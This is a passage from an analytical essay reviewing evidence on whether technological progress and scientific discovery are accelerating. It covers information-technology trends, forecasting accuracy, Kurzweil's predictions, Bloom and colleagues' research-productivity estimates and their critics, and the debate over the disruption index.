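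A more careful analysis partly supports him. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of storage, transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. Each series contains only record performances and spans several technologies, for example punch cards, then magnetic tape, then disks. The researchers fitted a curve that could grow exponentially, more slowly or faster. All six measures grew faster than exponentially by a statistically significant margin, meaning that their doubling times shrank.

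Nagy and colleagues could not determine what kind of acceleration this was. They compared a plain exponential with a hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and two exponentials joined at a single break. After penalizing curves for extra adjustable parameters, they found that the curve with one break scored best on five of the six measures, and that the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four. They considered all these differences too small to show which curve was right, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reach infinity too uncertain to be useful.

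The choice matters greatly for forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own data on computing speed, found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. If that was the only break, computing sped up once and has since improved at a steady exponential rate, whereas on a hyperbola it would still be speeding up. Nagy and colleagues prefer not to interpret the breaks in their data as technological revolutions, because a model that allows one new trend gives no reason to rule out more. They also warn that curves fitted to past data may predict the future badly. Their data come from a 2006 database, so they can't show whether the acceleration has continued.

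Accelerating improvement is harder to find outside computing. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) reports a superexponential trend in small arms over some 800 years, from bows to modern guns. The trend appears in an index that combines several attributes of a weapon, but not in projectile energy, an obvious measure of a weapon's power. The study used the historical data to decide how to combine the attributes, and that freedom makes a smooth trend easier to find than it would be with a measure chosen beforehand.

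### Could anyone have forecast these trends?

In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws of technological progress by hindcasting, which means forecasting years whose outcomes are already known. They used data on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Taking each year in turn, they fitted the laws to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what followed. After dropping one law that forecast badly, they had 37,745 errors to analyse.

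Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecast. On the fitted line, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 and a twenty-year forecast by a factor of about 3. Forecasts this accurate are useful for a technology like the transistor, whose cost falls more than a thousandfold in twenty years at its usual rate. They are of little use for a technology that improves by 2% a year, because the likely error is larger than the expected improvement. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

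Farmer and Lafond used a simpler rule on 53 technologies. They started from the latest cost and extended the average trend of the previous five years, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In their model, a lucky or unlucky year shifts the cost permanently, and the squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/m from misjudging the trend itself. Ten years ahead, with m = 5, misjudging the trend contributes twice as much as the later shocks. With m = 16 it contributes less than they do, so longer records help considerably. The observed errors grew with time much as the model predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster.

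If technologies usually improved at an accelerating rate, these forecasts, which assume a constant rate, would tend to underestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although they had fewer technologies to test at that range. This is evidence against a general tendency to accelerate, but it doesn't contradict the 2011 findings on information technology, because acceleration over a century may not show up in twenty years of data.

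The hindcasts probably make forecasting look easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their full records showed no significant improvement. Someone making a forecast at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. For example, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

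### Kurzweil's predictions, graded

Kurzweil also made detailed forecasts of life in 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which volunteers recruited online later graded. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they judged about 30% of the 2009 predictions true, about a third false, and the rest in between. For 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

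Readers disputed what such percentages mean. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys and that local roads would remain conventional. The volunteer who discussed this pair marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half the credit even though the more interesting prediction had failed. Other predictions tended to be right or wrong together, especially those about virtual reality, which made up most of the five predictions that every volunteer who graded them marked false. Critics of the grading replied that volunteers might not know how widely a technology had spread. They also pointed out that nobody had graded rival forecasters from 1999, so 30% might be a good score. Kurzweil counted far more of his predictions for 2009 as correct.

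These objections weaken the exact scores more than the contrast between the two sets. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that forecasters usually underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth. But his own twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones, mostly because he expected too much. Some readers suggested that he is right about the direction of change and only a decade early, or that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Either error counts against a law of acceleration, which is mainly a claim about speed.

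One of Kurzweil's failed predictions bears directly on the cascade of S-curves. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of computing circuitry by then. A reader who went through his predictions in 2020 found silicon still dominant and no sign of nanotubes. The same reader thought Kurzweil had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, which few people in 1999 would have predicted by extending the trends of the time. His boldest dated prediction, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), is still open. He expects AI to do everything a human can by 2029.

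Someone forecasting a single technology should therefore start by assuming that it will keep improving at its own constant percentage rate, with a margin of error that widens every year and some allowance for a stall. Assuming that the rate will rise requires further evidence. So far that evidence comes mainly from computing, where a single lasting jump in the rate in the mid-twentieth century would explain the record about as well as continuing acceleration.

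## Does more research buy proportionally more progress?

A technology can improve at a steady rate for decades while the work behind each improvement keeps growing. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but the last of those doublings took about 18 times as much research as the first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found rising research effort behind steady or slowing growth almost everywhere they looked. Their 2017 working paper gives the estimates for each field. Charles Jones had already added rising difficulty to earlier models of how research produces ideas in a paper published in 1995.

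### Counting researchers through their wages

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of "effective researchers" working on it. To get that number, they divide research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. If a laboratory's budget and salaries both double, it can hire the same number of people as before, so its research effort hasn't changed. Spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers the same money would have hired, and a badly paid researcher counts for less than a well-paid one.

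Bloom and colleagues tested an assumption in many models of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Jones had rejected this assumption in 1995, but several economists replied that a larger economy also makes more kinds of product. If a growing number of researchers spread out over more products, effort per product and research productivity might both stay constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity for individual products.

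### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Research effort rose 18-fold while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year (continuously compounded), so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The rise in effort is 8-fold if chip research spending is defined narrowly and 26-fold if it is defined broadly.

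US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds grew about 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection, the increases are much smaller, between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold. Across the four crops and two measures of research, research productivity fell in seven of eight cases. It rose only for cotton, by 1.3% a year, when crop protection research was included.

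US drug companies' research spending, adjusted for wages, rose 9-fold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Approvals per unit of spending fell to one-eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to one-fifth by 2014. A count of drugs doesn't measure how much good each one does, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved from particular diseases. They multiplied the share of deaths due to a disease by the average years lost per death and by the percentage fall in its death rate. They had no figures for spending by disease, so they measured research effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials.

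The results depend very much on whether research is counted in papers or trials. Between 1975 and 2006, the years of life saved per cancer paper fell by a factor of 1.2, while the years saved per cancer trial fell by a factor of 4.8. For heart disease, between 1968 and 2011, the factors were 5.3 and 25.3. If researchers divide the same work into more papers, measured productivity falls even though actual productivity hasn't changed. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterward, which suggests that ideas in a young field can get easier to find for a while.

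Finally, Bloom and colleagues followed publicly traded US companies, using sales growth as a sign of new ideas. Among 469 firms with records for three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold on average. Productivity rose in only 12% of the firms. This sample is weaker evidence than the data on chips or crops, because young firms usually grow fast and then slow down, whatever happens to their research.

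### Do new fields make up for old ones?

These cases can't show whether discovery in general gets harder. Engineers eventually struggled to improve the steam engine, but by then others were working on electric power. If people keep opening new fields, research productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady for the economy as a whole.

Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of US total factor productivity (TFP) with national research effort, measured as investment in research and other intellectual products, such as software and films, adjusted for wages. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of effort, fell 41-fold, because effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of just under 2. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep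 TFP growing at the same rate. It doubled its effort only about every 16 years, and TFP growth slowed.

Falling research productivity does not necessarily mean that easy discoveries are running out. Bloom and colleagues mention that firms may now spend more on defending their markets, and that reduced public funding for basic research may have made other research less productive. They also acknowledge that their conclusion might not hold if all the additional researchers went into improving existing products while the number inventing new kinds of product stayed the same. They think this unlikely because no existing growth model explains why it would happen in a growing population.

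In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, published in What's New Under the Sun, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed these results alongside other studies. He found that further improvements generally take more and more research across varied fields, with exceptions such as cotton.

### Falling productivity with high returns

Research productivity can fall even when research brings at least proportional progress, as the estimates of β show. Bloom and colleagues calculated β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. They assumed that λ is 1, so the returns to research effort, r, are 1/β.

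| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Soybeans | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Wheat | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Cotton, seeds only | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | not defined |
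| Firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by stock-market value | −9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Firms, by employment | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet r is far higher for chips. Research productivity is growth divided by the amount of effort, so it falls whenever β is above 0. By contrast, r is growth divided by the percentage growth of effort, and it drops below 1 only when β is larger than λ. If λ is 1, any β between 0 and 1 gives both falling research productivity and more than proportional returns.

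Chips fall in that range. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year and chip density by 35%, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density, a 32-fold gain. In the economy as a whole, effort grew by 4.3% a year and TFP by about 1.5%, so each doubling of effort came with a rise in TFP of only about a quarter. Research productivity in chips fell so quickly because even a small β adds up when density grows by 35% a year.

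Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculations with λ at 0.75, and research productivity still fell in nearly every series, though about a quarter more slowly. The value of r hardly changes, because λ and β fall by about the same proportion. For chips, β becomes about 0.15, so r is still 0.75 divided by 0.15, or about 5.

The choice of unit matters more. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues measure progress by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead and get a β of about 0.3, which implies an r of about 3. Other ways of adjusting for wages lower β for the whole economy to about 2.5, or an r of 0.4. So r stays well above 1 for chips and well below 1 for the economy. These figures are imprecise, because each is a ratio of two averages, and the calculation for chips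 leaves out researchers in other fields, such as materials science, who may have contributed to the progress.

With a positive β, the idea production function can produce steady economic growth from two such large opposing trends. It doesn't require every policy and outside event in history to cancel out into a constant growth rate, which Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* says would be an incredible coincidence. If technology runs ahead of research effort, new ideas become harder to find and growth slows. If technology falls behind, growth picks up again. Growth eventually settles at r times the growth of effort.

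### What counts as one idea?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most thorough attack on these results in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They object that Bloom and colleagues never study actual ideas, but define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year from 18 times the research effort. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questioned the use of a percentage scale as the benchmark in Bloom and colleagues' working paper.

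In a reply published with the essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for more than a century, and they concede in their paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. I think that concession settles most of the dispute here, since whether progress accelerates is a question about percentage growth. The value of r for chips doesn't depend on how an idea is defined, because it is based only on density and effort.

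The objection is stronger in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched to absolute years of life on the grounds that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose by a factor of 1.2 if each further year of life takes more ideas than the last. The medical results therefore can't be added to the others as evidence of one general pattern, and Bloom and colleagues give no β for them.

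Guzey and colleagues also note that US TFP has risen in a straight line since 1950, as Philippon's *Additive Growth* also finds. They see this as a reason to distrust the percentage scale, but it strengthens the case that research is getting harder. If TFP has gained the same amount each year since about 1930 while research effort rose 23-fold, then each unit of effort now adds a twenty-third as much as it did then, even in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues make the same argument in their reply.

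Additive growth would be more discouraging than a low r. If the percentage growth of TFP sank towards zero while research effort kept growing exponentially, returns to research would keep falling, so no fixed value of r could describe them. A few decades of data are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, especially as Philippon's straight-line trends are disputed. TFP also hasn't grown by constant additions everywhere. Italy's was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled.

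### Is TFP too poor a measure?

Guzey and colleagues use cases like Italy to argue that TFP shouldn't be used to measure innovation at all. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. TFP also misses most of the benefit of free services such as Wikipedia. To show how large that benefit might be, Guzey and colleagues ask the reader to choose between a salary of $200,000 without the internet and $100,000 with it.

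TFP is a bad guide to innovation over a decade or in a single country, but mismeasurement is harder to blame for a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Suppose everyone would choose the lower salary, so that the internet is worth as much as a doubling of income. Over 30 years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, and research productivity would still be less than a tenth of its 1930s level. But the same correction would raise r for recent decades from about 0.3 to perhaps 0.8. Unmeasured benefits are therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that exponential growth has become harder, though they could greatly change the estimated returns.

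Guzey and colleagues also try to explain away the 18-fold rise in chip research. They start from the narrow 8-fold estimate and suppose that half of that research had nothing to do with denser chips, that researchers became four times less productive as the best talent moved into software, and that ageing companies made everyone half as effective. On these assumptions, ideas for better chips became twice as easy to find. They don't believe this, and call constant effort "extremely unlikely", but the exercise is a fair warning about the exact figure. A smaller rise in effort would also mean a higher r for chips, because each percentage point of growth in effort would have produced more progress. With an 8-fold rise, r would be about 7.

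### Weaker researchers or scarcer equipment

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu start from the fact that people choose their occupation. Those with the greatest aptitude for research tend to go into it even when the profession is small, so an expanding profession draws in people with less aptitude, and average ability falls. If the number of researchers quadruples while their average ability halves, effective research effort only doubles. Part of the apparent rise in the difficulty of finding new ideas is then due to the fall in researchers' average ability.

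Bloom and colleagues expect wages to correct for this, since less able researchers should earn less and so count for less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay varies nearly as much as ability. In 1976, Steve Wozniak, who was about to found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.2 times the average for a male graduate. A related complaint is that universities inflate the count of researchers with badly paid staff who contribute little. According to the blog Nintil, this could apply to the figures for the whole economy but not to those for chips, which cover only the semiconductor industry.

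This correction doesn't help a government that plans to hire more researchers, because the new recruits would lower average ability too. But it could change estimates of r a lot. If falling ability cancelled half of the growth in US research effort, r for the economy would double. The correction would also matter if the additional researchers were copies of one AI system, since their average ability would not fall as their number grew.

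Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how researchers and equipment combine to produce patent applications. They built separate series for US researchers and for research equipment and other capital from 1968 to 2019, whereas most models count only researchers or lump all spending together. They found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that when equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers, laboratories raise the ratio of equipment to researchers by only 7% or 8%. Equipment and researchers therefore complement each other, and additional researchers achieve less if equipment doesn't keep up.

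Once they allowed for this, research productivity showed no overall downward trend. It fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and then began to fall again. They conclude that the economy is short of the equipment needed to find ideas, rather than ideas themselves.

Part of the disagreement again comes from units. Growiec and colleagues count new patent applications, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. Applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year. But as a share of all patents in force, applications per researcher fell by 1.3% a year, and Growiec and colleagues accept that exponential growth in ideas has become harder to maintain. Firms may also patent smaller inventions than they used to. If patents in force were used to measure the level of technology, r would be about 1, three times the value that TFP gives.

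Equipment is also a problem for the chip estimates. When Bloom and colleagues divide spending by wages, a computer that cost one researcher's salary counts the same in 1971 as in 2014, although the later machine is far more powerful. If better computers helped engineers design chips, the real research input grew more than 18-fold, and r is lower than 5.

### The burden of knowledge

Ideas could get harder to find because people take the easy ones first, which economists call fishing out. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth models) proposed another mechanism in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). Every discovery adds to what the next generation has to learn before it can contribute. Young researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising more narrowly, which means they need a team to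 cover what one person used to know.

He found signs of both. Inventors have been getting their first patents later in life, and research teams have grown. If a career ends at 65 and the age at which people reach the frontier rises from 25 to 30, each researcher loses an eighth of their productive years, not counting any time spent coordinating a larger team. Longer training could have other causes, such as employers demanding more qualifications, so the rise in age alone doesn't prove the mechanism.

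The burden of knowledge depends on how learners acquire what others already know, so a good theory can lighten it by replacing many separate facts with one principle. A machine could also lighten it by learning existing knowledge once and passing it on to all its copies. But faster learning would help much less if diminishing returns come mainly from fishing out, which depends on what remains to be discovered.

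### Are large cities evidence of increasing returns?

Some evidence seems to suggest the opposite. *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) compared US metropolitan areas and found that the number of patents scales with population to the power 1.27. A city with twice the population therefore has about 2.4 times as many patents, or 21% more per person. This does not by itself show that a world with twice as many researchers would make more than twice as many discoveries.

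Comparing cities doesn't show how total invention changes with population, because inventors move to large cities for jobs and colleagues, and companies concentrate their laboratories there. When an inventor moves from a small town to Boston, Boston gains patents and the town loses them, but the world total may not change. The same study found that the number of inventors rises with a city's population to the power 1.25, almost as steeply as the number of patents. Large cities have more patents per person mainly because they have more inventors per person. Patents per inventor rise by only about 1% when a city's population doubles.

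Some of the advantage may be real, since people who work near each other exchange ideas more easily. But the data for all the cities come from the same time, so the cities draw on the same stock of knowledge. Comparing them therefore can't show whether discoveries become harder as knowledge grows, which is what β measures. Measuring that requires records over time. If the amount of new technology produced each year had risen with US research effort to the power 1.27, the 23-fold rise in effort since the 1930s would have increased it more than 50-fold. The yearly gains in TFP have been closer to constant. The city data are at most evidence about λ, and the nearly constant number of patents per inventor suggests a λ of about 1, the value that Bloom and colleagues assume.

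## Is science discovering more or only publishing more?

Economists judge research by what it adds to output or to a product's performance, and many discoveries add to neither for decades. Papers are a more direct product of science. The historian Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science, estimated in the early 1960s that the scientific literature doubled every ten to fifteen years, which is growth of roughly 5% to 7% a year. He didn't expect this to last, because another hundredfold increase would require more scientists than people.

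Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases to trace publications back to the beginnings of modern science. They found the cumulative total grew by 4.1% a year on average, doubling every 17.3 years. At that rate, the literature grows about 56-fold in a century, and half of all papers ever published are less than 18 years old.

The curve that fit best had five periods with different growth rates, which Bornmann and colleagues link to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. An earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz (2015), which counted the works that later papers cite, put growth at under 1% a year before the mid-eighteenth century and at 8% to 9% after the Second World War. That would make the growth of publishing superexponential over the long run, although the method leaves out papers that nobody cites.

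Even a rising growth rate would be weak evidence of faster discovery, because a count of papers gives a minor correction the same weight as the paper on the structure of DNA. Universities reward researchers for publishing, so researchers can benefit from dividing one result among three papers. The databases also contain much that isn't research. Microsoft Academic, one of the four, had 212 million records, and more than a third had no document type. Bornmann and colleagues also found that British publications had grown only slightly faster than the British economy, as one would expect if papers mainly reflect how much money a country spends on science. In the idea production function, the number of papers is therefore closer to research effort, R, than to the stock of ideas, A. It could show that discovery is accelerating only if its growth rate rose while the average paper contained at least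 as much discovery as before.

### Which papers displace their sources?

The best-known attempt to measure discovery is the consolidation-disruption index, or CD index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It is based on the expectation that later authors will cite a paper without its sources if it made earlier work obsolete, and will cite both if it built on earlier work that remains useful.

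To score a paper, one collects the papers from the following five years that cite it or any of its sources. P is the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and a source, and S the number that cite only a source. Then

CD = (P − B) / (P + B + S)

The index runs from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it. The first row of the table shows an invented paper, and the other two show how its score can change even though the paper stays the same.

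| Case | P | B | S | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly disruptive paper | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 30 more papers cite its sources | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |
| The database has lost its reference list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the disruption index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score of papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents on computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010. Most of the decline came early. Scores also fell among papers in leading journals and Nobel-winning papers.

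These are averages, and the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. If the index is right, science kept producing breakthroughs at a constant rate while the number of ordinary papers multiplied. The stock of breakthroughs would then have grown linearly, much as Philippon found for TFP.

The scores of famous papers give some reason to doubt the index. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62, which marks it as disruptive, as expected. But David Baltimore's 1970 paper on RNA viruses, which upset the belief that genetic information flows only from DNA to RNA, scores −0.55 and so counts as strongly consolidating. A trend in the average could still be informative if such errors were equally common in every decade. That requires databases to have recorded references equally well throughout, and authors to have cited for the same reasons and with reference lists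 of similar length. Critics dispute each of these conditions.

### Missing references and longer lists

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) focuses on records like the one in the table's last row. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Park and colleagues' data contained about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1, but a fault in their plotting software left these out of the charts of the scores. Records without references became rarer over time. Suppose 30% of early records score 1 only because their references are missing, this share later falls to 3%, and every other record scores 0. The average score then drops by 90% without any change in science.

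When Holst and colleagues removed all papers and patents with a score of 1 from Park and colleagues' data, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. This is a crude test, because it also discards any real breakthroughs with that score. But removing only the papers without references had a similar effect in SciSciNet, an open database that Holst and colleagues used because the original one, Web of Science, isn't freely available. They also checked the original documents for random samples of the records that listed no references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have them.

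Even if every reference list were complete, another problem would remain. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that reference lists have become much longer. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. As lists lengthen, more papers happen to cite a given paper's sources, so S grows and the score moves towards zero, as in the table's second row. The companion paper *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) derives this from the formula. The number of citations to a paper's sources appears only in the denominator, and it can grow without limit relative to the number of citations to the paper itself.

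Petersen and colleagues tested the argument on simulated citation networks that did not model the quality of ideas. As reference lists grew, the average disruptiveness score fell about as much as in the real data. When the simulation kept the lists at a constant length from a certain date, the decline reversed. The researchers then analysed 7.8 million real papers from 1995 to 2015, excluding those with fewer than ten references and adjusting for the length of the lists. Disruptiveness rose slightly after 2005, but the trend over the full two decades amounted to only 0.00045 on a scale from −1 to 1. It would be unwise to call this an acceleration, or to call the original decline a collapse.

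### The dispute in 2026

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025) answers Holst's group by applying that group's statistical model to Park and colleagues' data. The model treats papers without references separately and adjusts for changes in citation practice. The average disruptiveness score still falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Park and colleagues call the decline in papers large because it nearly equals the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. The same figures could also mean that the index barely separates Nobel-winning papers from average ones.

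The unadjusted averages fell by 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. After adjustment, only about a fifth of the decline remains for papers and roughly half for patents.

Park and colleagues make a stronger case against the data Holst's group used. They estimate that a fifth of the SciSciNet sample isn't research, and they list editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Curious George* picture books, which by their nature have no references. Of the 100 papers whose documents Holst's group had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. SciSciNet's error rate therefore can't simply be applied to the original study. Park and colleagues add that some great papers really did cite nothing, including Dennis Gabor's on holography.

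Their answer to citation inflation is less complete. A version of the index that leaves out S also declines, and it stays flat when the citations are shuffled at random. Petersen and colleagues reply that this decline is much weaker, and that longer reference lists can explain it too.

*Nature* published a revised version of the critique, together with the reply, on 12 August 2026. The critique's new title says only that faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, still says in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels, that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but he adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, counts more than 100 studies that support a decline. Studies that use the same index can share the same bias, so the count may overstate the support,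 but some rely on text or other evidence instead. According to Park and colleagues, several studies also find rising disruptiveness in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which a purely mechanical decline wouldn't produce.

Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, decline to take sides. They say the exchange has not settled the debate, and they attribute part of the difficulty to closed data. The Economist likewise called it debatable whether science is running out of discoveries. The drop of more than 90% is no longer a credible estimate of how much science has changed. A smaller decline may be real, at least before 1995, but nobody has shown how much of it reflects changes in discovery rather than in citation habits.

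Even with better data, it would remain unclear how displacing earlier work relates to discovery. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) describes a study of more than 12 million scientists, which found that researchers produce less disruptive work as they age but more work that combines existing ideas in new ways. Wang (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reported on another 2026 study, which followed about 206,000 scientists with careers of over 40 years. Their chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with experience, but the chance of writing one that later work did not displace in turn rose from about 1% early in a career to 2.2% after 40 years. Whether originality declines or improves over a career therefore depends on which kind of originality one counts.

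### Crowded fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest that the growth in papers may itself hold back new ideas. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, measuring how unequally citations were distributed in each subject each year and how much the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers changed from year to year. In years when a field published more papers, citations went more heavily to already famous papers and the ranking changed less. New papers rarely became highly cited and were unlikely to disrupt existing work.

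A plausible reason is that nobody can read everything in a large field, so readers and reviewers rely on the papers everyone knows. Authors then relate their work to these papers so that others can see where it fits. If so, doubling the number of papers in a field yields less than twice as many ideas that change it, which corresponds to a λ below 1.

However, fields usually grow as they get older, and Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they can't rule out time as the real cause. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a productive one and grow because of it. A stable list of famous papers would then be a sign of success. It would indicate a slowdown only if it were stable because better ideas go unnoticed. Researchers may also keep citing an old paper out of habit, for instance as the standard reference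 for a method, while the ideas in their field change quickly.

### New words and old prizes

Studying the words in paper titles avoids the problems of citation data. Park and colleagues found that the number of different words in titles, divided by the total number of words, fell by 76% to 88% between 1945 and 2010, depending on the field. But this ratio tends to fall whenever the number of titles grows, because common words recur.

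Staša Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, avoided this by comparing samples with equal numbers of articles. She used phrases in titles to count the distinct concepts in 20 million articles from physics, astronomy and biomedicine. The range of concepts did not necessarily grow fastest when the number of publications did. In the review *Science of Science* (2018), Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues conclude from such evidence that the number of papers grows exponentially while the range of ideas grows only linearly.

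That conclusion holds only if new phrases appear in proportion to new ideas. Renaming an old idea adds a phrase without a discovery, and researchers can learn a great deal about "protein folding" while still using the same phrase. Samples of equal size can also understate growth. If most of the extra papers are on popular topics, a sample will look narrow even though the whole literature covers more concepts than before.

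For *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018), Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. They then calculated how often a discovery from one decade was judged more important than those from other decades. The 93 physicists rated the 1910s to the 1930s most highly, while chemists and biomedical researchers saw a slight improvement over the century. Collison and Nielsen concluded that the most important discoveries had arrived at a nearly constant rate, despite a vast increase in people and money.

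The survey has the advantage of asking scientists directly about importance, but it depends on them judging old and new work by the same standard. The comparison favours early discoveries such as quantum mechanics, which has had a century to prove its value and enter the textbooks. The delay between a discovery and its prize has also lengthened, so recent decades have fewer prizewinning discoveries to compare. The Nobel committees award one prize per field each year, however many candidates there are. The survey can therefore show whether the best discoveries have become more important, but it would miss growth in the number of discoveries just below them.

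If the average paper still contains as much discovery as it used to, knowledge has grown exponentially, by about 4% a year. Counts of disruptive papers, distinct concepts and great discoveries suggest growth closer to linear. All of these measures are weak enough to miss a real acceleration, and most of the data end before 2020, too early to show much effect from recent AI tools. Scientific output has grown exponentially, but no agreed measure shows discovery growing faster than that.

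## Can new discoveries combine fast enough to outrun their rising difficulty?

Many inventions combine things that already exist. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and the wine press. Each invention can become a component of later ones, so the number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of components. That growth might offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

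Each component can be in or out of a combination, so adding a component doubles the number of possible combinations. With n components there are 2^n combinations: 1,024 for ten components, about a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty.

### A long flat stretch, then a blow-up

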